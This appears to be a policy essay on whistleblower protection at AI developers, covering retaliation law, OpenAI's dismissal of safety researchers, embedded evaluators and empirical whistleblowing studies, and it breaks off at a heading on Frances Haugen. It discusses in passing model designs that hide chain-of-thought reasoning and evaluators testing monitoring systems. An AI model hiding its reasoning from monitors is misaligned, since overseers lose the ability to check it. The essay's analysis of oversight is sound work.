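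Courts don't treat every slight as retaliation. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the US Supreme Court asked whether the treatment might have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining. A railway had moved Sheila White from driving a forklift to dirtier work on the track at the same pay, and the Court upheld the jury's verdict for her. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005), California's Supreme Court required a material effect on the terms of employment but let juries consider a series of small injuries together. Both plaintiffs had opposed discrimination, and courts have applied these standards to whistleblowers' claims. A researcher who is left out of one meeting has no claim, but she may have one if she loses her meetings, computing time and project within two months.

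Companies also must be able to correct or dismiss people who do poor work, including people who have reported something. Suppose the engineer who reported the skipped biological weapons test gets a bad performance review three months later. If her manager's notes from before the report describe missed deadlines, and colleagues who missed similar deadlines got the same rating, this looks like ordinary management. If her earlier reviews were good and those colleagues kept their ratings, it looks like retaliation. Dates can mislead, though, because a manager who knows a report is coming can start a critical file early, and an employee's work may really get worse during a long conflict with her boss.

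### How an employee proves it

The engineer would normally have to prove that she made a protected disclosure, that her employer knew or suspected she had, that the employer then treated her adversely, and that the disclosure helped cause that treatment.

Knowledge of the report can be hard to prove, because the executive who signs the dismissal may never have heard of it. American courts can still hold the company liable if a supervisor who resented the report steered that executive's decision. The employee will seldom have an email in which a manager admits the motive, so she has to prove the causal link from circumstances, such as a dismissal soon after the report, a changing explanation, a skipped step in the usual disciplinary procedure, or a colleague who broke the same rule and kept his job.

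Laws differ in how strong a causal link they require between a report and a dismissal. Under a "but-for" test, a dismissed employee must show that the company would not have dismissed her if she had not made the report. Under a "contributing factor" test, she only has to show that her report played some part in the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have dismissed her anyway.

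Suppose a jury is sure that the report played a part but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Under the but-for test she loses, because she had to show that the company probably would not have dismissed her without the report. Under the other test, the company has to prove to the higher standard that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts do not put a number on that standard, but if we take it to be about 75%, she wins. The tests therefore give different results whenever the jury's estimate is between 50% and 75%. A case with mixed motives and poor records could easily fall in that range.

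California's Supreme Court applied the easier test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint manufacturer, reported that his supervisor had told him to mistint slow-selling paint so the company would not have to buy it back. The company later dismissed him, citing poor performance. The court held that he did not have to prove this reason false, because an employer can have a genuine complaint about someone's work and also want to punish them for reporting misconduct.

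In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not prove that the employer was hostile or intended to retaliate. This could matter at an AI developer, where a manager may like and respect a researcher but conclude from her reports that she is a security risk.

| Law | What the employee must show about the cause | What the employer must show |
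|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Her report was a contributing factor | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
| SB 53 | The same | The same |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | The same | The same |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | The same | The same |
| Dodd-Frank Act | It acted "because of" her report, which courts may read as but-for | Usually a legitimate reason, which she can then try to disprove |
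| New York Labor Law | It acted "because" of her report, probably but-for | Usually a legitimate reason, which she can then try to disprove |
| UK Employment Rights Act, dismissal | Her report was the only or main reason | Normally, what its real reason was |
| UK Employment Rights Act, lesser harm | Her report had more than a trivial influence | Its grounds for the treatment |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only that she reported and then suffered harm | Justified grounds for what it did |

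The EU rule favours employees most, because the employer has to explain its actions from the outset and holds most of the evidence. Oddly, under the British rules, a researcher whose report was one of several reasons for her treatment may win if the company took away her project but lose if it dismissed her.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety there, around 1 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article from later that month, gives the fullest account of what led up to the dismissals. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

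In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August he and others wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

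Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang had signed an open letter calling for slower AI development.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff questioned several employees and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

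The Wall Street Journal first reported the news on 1 October without naming them. A spokesperson quoted by Common Dreams said an investigation had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to The Information and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak and no longer knew what OpenAI allowed. They urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

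Each also described the reason OpenAI had given. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Wang said the reason in her case was access to an executive's email. In a post quoted by Financial Express, she said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

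OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in their letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and agreed with their letter that models must be kept monitorable. Associated Press (2026) noted that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons. In a statement reported by KJZZ, OpenAI added that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

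Later that month a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested a reply by 13 November, though a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel one. It is unclear whether OpenAI replied.

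California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the suit but does not mention the dismissals. None of this coverage describes a lawsuit by the researchers.

### Applying the legal test

OpenAI says it dismissed all three, so the adverse action is not in dispute. It also knew that they had spoken up. Balesni had raised the monitoring problem in front of the chief scientist, and OpenAI's statement of 9 October praised the three for their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". All three had also publicly criticised the company or its industry. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but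 very happy that it let him say so.

It is much less clear whether any of them made a protected disclosure. The letter of 8 October came after the dismissals, so it cannot be the basis of a claim about them. Under California's general law, they would need an earlier report of something they reasonably believed to be illegal, and a proposal that the industry avoid certain designs is not obviously such a report. SB 53 might help them more. The three worked on safety and so may count as covered employees, and a loss of monitoring could contribute to a catastrophic loss of control. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive might qualify if he warned of a specific and substantial danger. His messages to Greenblatt would probably not qualify, because neither Redwood Research nor METR is on the Act's list of recipients.

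Wang might have a different claim, because she signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, and California forbids employers to control employees' political activity by threatening to fire them. But she counted 1,385 other signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of staff at the leading labs. OpenAI presumably employed many of them, and if it kept them, her signature is a less likely reason for her dismissal.

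The evidence on cause points both ways. OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of monitoring at the same hour, and by their account gave them no written reasons. On the other hand, they had been arguing their case for months without losing their jobs, and the dismissals followed a leak that any company would have investigated. A court would need several facts that neither side has made public:

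- what information OpenAI believes each researcher mishandled, and which written rule this broke;
- what the investigators found about the other employees they questioned, and whether any of those people kept their jobs after doing the same things;
- who decided on the dismissals, when, and what that person knew about the researchers' warnings;
- what each researcher had reported inside the company, to whom, and in what words.

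How OpenAI treated the other employees could be the most revealing of these. If colleagues with no record of criticism had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and received only a warning, OpenAI would have trouble proving that it would have dismissed the three researchers anyway. If it dismissed or severely disciplined everyone who had done so, its account would be much stronger. Signal's disappearing messages make it harder for both sides to prove their case, because the missing text might have shown a leak or cleared the researchers.

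### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. In a similar earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was not clear at the time what the two had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

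In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said he shared the memo with some board members after a security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning. By his account, the alleged leak was a document about safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He said OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him instead of warning him again because of the memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

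If OpenAI did tell him that, he had a direct statement linking his dismissal to an internal warning. The 2026 researchers have not described receiving one. His memo was probably not a protected disclosure, because weak security at an AI developer broke no specific California law at the time. A colleague who wrote the same memo today would have a better case, since poor security could now violate SB 53.

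Aschenbrenner's case also shows why a suspicious dismissal may not be retaliation in the legal sense. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who reportedly helped to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Transformer notes that Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. If a company dismissed an employee for taking the losing side in a boardroom fight, the reason it gave might be false, but the employee would have no whistleblower claim.

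### When sharing becomes leaking

In both disputes, a researcher sent something to an outside expert and believed he was allowed to. Such disputes are likely to become more common as companies bring in outsiders to check their work. An evaluator cannot test a safeguard without learning how it works, so an employee assigned to help has to disclose information she would normally keep secret. Whether a message is part of her job or a leak may depend on the topic, the app she used and the recipient's role at the time.

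Greenblatt was both a Redwood Research scientist campaigning for a rule that OpenAI might not want and a METR contractor reading OpenAI's logs with the company's agreement. A remark about how hard it is to monitor a new design could have been useful to him in both roles. Korbak could reasonably have thought he was helping the inquiry, but a security officer who saw the remark on an unapproved app could reasonably have suspected a leak.

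The companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worry evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. In that review, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, where they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, staff are to share information freely except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

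That exception is clear, and it protects a secret that rivals would value. But the fired researchers' warnings were about architecture. An Anthropic employee who feared that a new design would make a model impossible to monitor might be unable to explain why to METR, the evaluator best placed to judge. She could tell METR that monitoring had become less reliable and let it test for that, which would probably work for an existing model but not for one the company was still designing.

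OpenAI did not drop METR after the dismissals, though Korbak had feared it might. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who will work inside the company. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

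The terms clarify what employees may do, but they also restrict conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to staff and that none could read the internal messaging system. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

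Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction guards against publishing gossip as a finding. But for an employee with an unwelcome fact, it would help to tell Apollo where to find the evidence, because her word alone may never appear in its report.

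### Safeguards before a dismissal

A company could prevent some of these disputes, and make the rest easier to resolve, by giving written reasons for a dismissal. California does not generally require this, so OpenAI may have broken no rule if it gave its reasons orally. In Britain, an employee with two years' service can demand a written statement. Minnesota gives a dismissed worker 15 working days to ask for the truthful reason and the employer ten working days to supply it. The statement should name the rule, the conduct and the date. An employer that later gives a different reason will then have to explain the change, and an employee who has misunderstood the charge can correct her account before publishing it.

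OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That is a good reason not to argue about them on social media, but it doesn't justify withholding the explanation from the person concerned. Companies may also fear that a written accusation will bring a defamation suit, so Minnesota bars the worker from suing for defamation over the statement. If the explanation contains secrets, the company could let her and her lawyer read that part in its offices. The main limitation is that a manager can still hide his motive in writing, and although a false explanation is easier to test when it is written down, someone still has to test it.

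That is the argument for an independent review before the company dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. The reviewer should come from outside the employee's management line and the security team that investigated her, and should hear her side. He would check whether the evidence supports the charge, whether the rule was in writing at the time, and how the company treated others who broke it. A board committee could appoint him, but any member who had discussed the disputed concern with the employee should step aside, since that member may be a witness.

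A company can suspend a suspected leaker's access the same day and keep paying her while a reviewer reads the files, so a review doesn't require leaving her at her desk. For a researcher on $500,000 a year, a two-week review would cost about $19,000 in salary. American civil servants already have a similar protection. The Office of Special Counsel can ask for a 45-day halt to a dismissal that it suspects is retaliation.

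A more serious worry is that employees who expect to lose their jobs will file a safety concern to get the extra protection. Some would, but they would gain only a few weeks' pay and a second look at the evidence. Reviews should be compulsory only for dismissals and other severe penalties, because otherwise managers would need permission for every critical appraisal. Such reviews would not cover cases where a manager quietly takes away a researcher's projects. The company could find out about those with less effort than a review by calling the reporter after a few months, as OpenAI's policy provides for in some cases.

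Investigators should also limit what they look at on personal phones. Someone who unlocks her phone to show that she didn't leak anything may expose messages to a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator, and colleagues who hear about it will be slower to contact any of them. An outside examiner could search for the suspected material and report only matches.

The third safeguard is a written rule on what staff may share with evaluators, which Korbak has asked companies to adopt. It should say:

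- which topics are open, which need permission and which are closed;
- who can give permission, and how quickly they must answer;
- which devices and apps staff may use, and whether messages may disappear;
- what to do when a recipient also works or campaigns for someone else;
- that a first breach made in good faith leads to a warning, unless it caused serious harm.

The last item would turn OpenAI's promise to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes into something an employee could cite. A rule requiring approved apps and saved messages would also protect her, because she could show exactly what she had said. If such a rule had been in force in August, OpenAI and Korbak would have had much less to argue about.

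A rule that lets only a few pre-approved people talk to an evaluator is clear but bad, because the evaluator may never hear from the engineer who noticed the problem. Companies should let any employee take a safety concern to an embedded evaluator in confidence, with the evaluator bound to keep the company's secrets. Architecture could stay closed to most evaluators if at least one person with security clearance from the company could discuss it. Legislators could help by adding qualified evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected disclosure. They would need to define "qualified evaluator" carefully. Otherwise an employee's friend at a research group could claim to be one, and companies would have good reason to stop inviting evaluators in.

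## What studies of whistleblowing have measured

No AI developer publishes regular figures on its internal reports, so the numbers on whistleblowing come from other industries, mostly cases of fraud and workplace safety. Researchers in those fields can use court records and inspection results to check whether a report was right. They have used these records to estimate how often staff keep quiet and how much harm comes to those who speak up.

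### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case. Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees have an advantage because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it.

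The method probably undercounts employees who expose fraud. Dyck and colleagues credit whoever started the events that made a fraud public, so they attribute the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive who had warned Enron's chairman. If an employee secretly tips off a reporter, the newspaper gets the credit. The study also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that a company stopped early, so it cannot show how often internal warnings work.

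### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems its staff know about and what share they report. Suppose staff at Company A know of 100 serious problems and report 20% of them, while staff at Company B know of 50 and report 60%. Company B receives 30 reports and Company A receives 20, even though Company B has half as many problems. Managers are unaware of 20 problems at Company B and 80 at Company A.

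Publicity can also raise the number of tips. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes. A press release could therefore bring in more tips even if wrongdoing and trust stayed the same.

Small changes in reporting rates mean very little. An article on JD Supra says that companies received 1.44 reports per 100 employees in the 2022 fiscal year and 1.46 in 2023, and calls the increase "unequivocally a good thing". At a developer with 5,000 staff, the same increase would be from 72 reports a year to 73.

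The largest study of internal reports, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), analysed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, the hotline provider that Anthropic uses. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower. If a high count mainly reflected wrongdoing rather than trust in the reporting system, these companies should have faced more lawsuits and fines.

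*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by Stubben and Welch, gives the size of the effect from an earlier draft. It compares companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one with more hotline use than five-sixths of companies. In the next year, the company with more hotline use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

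This is good evidence against treating a high count of reports as a warning sign, but weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A company with honest and competent managers will probably have less wrongdoing and more employees willing to report it. It would have fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. Stubben and Welch found that more profitable companies used their hotlines more and that companies with weaker corporate governance used them less, which fits this explanation.

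About 55% of the reports concerned HR matters such as harassment, 8% concerned workplace safety and 0.7% concerned accounting. Most of the reports an AI developer receives might likewise be unrelated to its models, and a published total alone would not show this.

### How fear of dismissal affects reporting

A better way to separate trust from wrongdoing is to find something that changes employees' willingness to report without changing the amount of wrongdoing. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in US unemployment benefits. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly, so employees have less to fear from speaking up, but they do not make a factory more dangerous.

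After the increases, employees filed more complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified and that staff had previously kept quiet about real hazards. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely. This effect matters for enforcement because employees' reports trigger more than half of OSHA's inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

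Another version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9% if a law completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs. By that estimate, staff now withhold about 27 of every 100 complaints they would make to the regulator if their jobs were safe. The estimate is less certain than the basic finding because no law protects jobs completely, and because it extrapolates from changes in benefits that replace only part of a wage.

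The effect would probably differ in size at an AI company. A researcher with $2 million in equity would barely notice a rise in unemployment benefits, and she may fear losing her reputation more than going a few months without pay. But the study gives good reason to think that some valid warnings go unreported when staff fear dismissal.

Legal protection against retaliatory firing seems to make workplaces safer. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) studied US states' adoption of the judge-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy. It found that the rule substantially reduced injuries and that its spread explains 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Deaths are hard to hide, so the result for deaths does not depend on how many people complained. However, the rule also protects workers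 who claim compensation for an injury, so whistleblowing may account for only part of the improvement.

In a 2022 working paper, Johnson and colleagues found that statutes against retaliatory firing improved safety only when employers faced strong enough penalties. This suggests that SB 53's maximum fine of $10,000 for retaliation may be too small to improve safety, although an employee's lawsuit could cost a company much more. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act affected who exposed fraud, but their data ended about two years after Congress passed the act, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

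### Paying people to report

Under the False Claims Act, an employee who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined changes in the rewards themselves. The study used more than 5,000 whistleblower lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 and three appeals-court decisions that improved whistleblowers' prospects of payment in some parts of the country but not others. Comparing the affected courts with the rest allowed it to remove trends common to both.

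Dey and colleagues found that courts affected by higher rewards received 6.9% more lawsuits. The government spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%, contrary to critics' prediction that higher rewards would attract baseless claims. Employees did not become less likely to raise the matter internally first. This is strong evidence for rewards in cases of fraud against the government, though Dey and colleagues caution that rewards may work differently elsewhere.

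The same study compared as many as 1,168 whistleblowers with similar colleagues and found that they lost up to 8.6% of their income, or $6,500 a year. Their expected reward averaged about $140,000, which would cover that loss for more than 21 years. But the study inferred each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, so someone who took a large pay cut and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. Rewards also vary widely, with many whistleblowers receiving nothing and a few receiving millions.

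Whistleblowers may also help the authorities penalize companies for fraud. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes research linking whistleblowers' involvement in fraud investigations to an 8.5% increase in the likelihood of financial penalties for the company. Part of this association may exist because people are more willing to come forward when the evidence is already strong.

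*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes rewards for AI whistleblowers. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and the paper suggests a higher share for AI unless the penalties are very large, since AI staff may be giving up lucrative careers. SB 53 caps the penalty for a large developer that breaks its framework at $1 million. Even at 30%, the reward would be $300,000, less than a year's pay for a researcher earning $500,000. Penalties would therefore need to be larger for rewards to have much effect on senior staff.

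An office that pays rewards also needs staff to read the tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and made awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that it has 30 to 50 employees to sort them, or about 500 to 830 tips per employee. An AI office would receive far fewer tips, but each one could take much longer to assess.

### How often reporters suffer retaliation

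Estimates of how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths, mainly because researchers have studied very different people.

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation; the range reflects cases in which the facts were unclear. Their careers suffered in 43–57% of cases and benefited in 17–30%.

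These are famous people whose warnings mostly succeeded, and they probably differ from a typical employee who reports something. Only 13% of them sought anonymity, while the employee remained unnamed in 45% of the employee-exposed frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study. Surveys cover more ordinary cases. *The SEC Whistleblower Program Year in Review*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, cites a survey from the early 2010s in which 21% of employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation.

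| People studied | Share who suffered retaliation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Named employees who exposed large corporate frauds | 82% | Dyck and colleagues |
| Employees who sued over fraud against the government | 79% | Dey and colleagues |
| Well-known whistleblowers | 57–67% | Beri and Baker |
| Employees who reported any misconduct at work | 21% | Survey cited by Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance |

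The highest figure is the least precise. Dey and colleagues point out that it comes from only 17 people, so 14 suffered retaliation. Even if they had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly have been from 59% to 94%.

All four figures rely heavily on what the whistleblowers said, and the studies of lawsuits and exposed frauds also miss people whose companies listened. If a manager thanks an engineer and fixes the problem, the engineer has no reason to sue and no journalist will write about her. For the same reason, we should not read too much into Dey and colleagues' finding that companies opened an internal investigation in only 6% of the cases studied. The survey is probably the best guide to what happens after an ordinary report, while the studies of lawsuits and famous cases are probably the best guide to serious disputes that end up outside the company.

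### Is it more dangerous to report internally?

About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers first reported internally, and 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. Campaigners often cite these figures, which together seem to show that reporting internally is very dangerous.

If internal reporters are 75% of whistleblowers and 95% of those who suffer retaliation, their share of the retaliation is 1.27 times their share of whistleblowers (0.95/0.75). For other whistleblowers, the ratio is 0.2 (0.05/0.25). Dividing 1.27 by 0.2 suggests that internal reporters face about 6.3 times the risk of retaliation that other whistleblowers do.

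AIWI traces the 75% to the SEC's annual report for 2021, which describes people who received awards. The 95% probably comes from research by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, although AIWI attributes it to cases "documented by the SEC". The firm's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* says that its staff studied retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts over eight years, and that internal whistleblowers accounted for "over 90%" of them.

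Other sources give higher figures for award recipients. According to Bloomberg Law's *Government Whistleblower and Compliance Programs Share Same Goals*, 62% of those who received awards from 2012 to 2017 were insiders, and nearly 83% of these insiders had reported internally first. National Law Review puts the share of recipients at about 85%. The choice of figures makes a big difference to the apparent risk:

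| Award recipients who reported internally first | Apparent risk if 90% of retaliation cases were internal | Apparent risk if 95% were internal |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 times | 6.3 times |
| 83% | 1.8 times | 3.9 times |
| 85% | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |

The calculation takes its two percentages from different groups of people, so better figures would not fix it. Only people who reported to the SEC can win an SEC award, but those who brought retaliation cases can include employees who reported only to a manager.

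In a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees with a concern, 9,500 tell their company first and 500 go straight to the SEC. In both groups, 2% suffer retaliation and bring a case, or 190 internal reporters and 10 external ones. Forty people win SEC awards, 30 of whom told their company first. Internal reporters therefore account for 95% of the retaliation cases and 75% of the award winners, even though the risk of retaliation is the same for both groups.

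The calculation also doesn't separate where someone reported from whether her employer knew about it. A company can't punish an employee for a confidential tip to the SEC if it never suspects that she sent one. Kohn and Petit, in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, think the option of anonymity has helped reduce retaliation against external reporters. If so, secrecy protects them, and an employee whom the company identifies as the SEC's source would lose that protection. A well-run anonymous hotline inside the company could offer some of the same protection.

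Some employees also go to the SEC because their company has already punished them for an internal report. Others may never bring a retaliation case because it would reveal their names. Both patterns make external reporting look safer than it would be for someone whose employer knew about the report.

To measure the difference properly, researchers would have to follow employees with similar concerns from the day they first spoke up, include those who gave up after an internal report, and record whether each employer knew who had reported. None of the sources for the two figures did this. Internal reporting may well be riskier than a confidential report to an agency, but nobody knows by how much. The two figures are less useful to an employee at an AI company than knowing who will receive her report and whether that person can keep her name secret.

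### From fraud to forecasts of AI risk

The evidence from fraud cases applies fairly well to an engineer's report that a company skipped a biological weapons test, because there is a rule and the company's files can show whether it was broken. If lawmakers offered rewards, an agency could pay the engineer a share of the fine.

The disputed threshold is much harder to study. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that releasing the model will lead to a major cyberattack, and the rest of the panel thinks the chance is 0.5%. The company releases the model and no major cyberattack follows. Both sides thought this was by far the most likely outcome, so it favours the panel by only 0.995 to 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1, though many people would conclude that the panel was right. It would take about 50 similar releases without an attack to favour the panel by 10 to 1.

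Researchers therefore cannot judge such warnings by later events, whereas Dey and colleagues could judge lawsuits by whether companies settled. Stubben and Welch's approach would not work either, because a developer that ignored every such warning might go years without a lawsuit. Rewards are also impractical, because when a company has broken no rule, there is no fine from which an agency could pay them.

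AI staff may also have much less time. The wrongdoing was continuing in 80% of Beri and Baker's cases, and where they knew when it ended, it had typically lasted about three years. Iwasaki (2025) points out that collecting evidence takes time, and that outside agencies require stronger proof than companies do for internal reports. An accountant can wait for another quarter's false invoices before going to the SEC, but a researcher who objects to next week's release has only days, and a few more months might not give her proof anyway. She will depend more on her company's internal procedures than the accountant does, because hardly anyone outside the company can act on an uncertain warning in time.

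She can improve her chances by adding a prediction the company can check before the release. For example, she could predict that the model will pass most of its cyberattack exercises once it has simple tools. The result would show whether she was right about why the model failed, though not whether the risk of a major attack is 5% or 0.5%.

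## What happened to internal warnings at technology companies

The fraud studies seldom show what a company did after it received a warning and before newspapers reported it. A few technology cases are better documented. Two are from Facebook, now Meta, and are several years old. The others involve AI products or developers.

### Sophie Zhang at Facebook

Sophie Zhang joined Facebook in 2018 as a data scientist on a team that dealt with fake likes and comments. She found that much of the apparent support for Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Honduras, was fake. People running his page had set up hundreds of other pages, with ordinary names and photographs, and used them to like his posts. She later found a network in Azerbaijan that harassed the opposition and independent media.

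She told her managers and then senior executives. By her account, nobody seriously disputed the facts, but the company prioritized the United States, western Europe and a few other places. The Guardian reported in April 2021 that Facebook took almost a year to act on Honduras and 14 months on Azerbaijan.

Facebook dismissed Zhang in September 2020 for poor performance. She had spent much of her time working against political manipulation, which was not her assigned job. She refused a $64,000 severance payment because it came with a non-disparagement clause, and on her last day she posted a long memo for her colleagues. BuzzFeed News soon obtained it. The following spring, after deciding that pressure from inside the company had failed, she gave The Guardian her documents and her name.

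Facebook replied that it fundamentally disagreed with her account of its priorities and had taken down more than 100 networks of coordinated fake activity. It removed the Azerbaijani network in October 2020, weeks after the memo became public. The timing suggests that publicity helped prompt the removal, but Facebook may already have been preparing it. Nobody has established whether her warnings contributed to her dismissal.

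An investigator who only checked Zhang's facts would have confirmed them and closed the case, but she needed someone with the power to assign more staff to Honduras.

### Frances Haugen at Facebook

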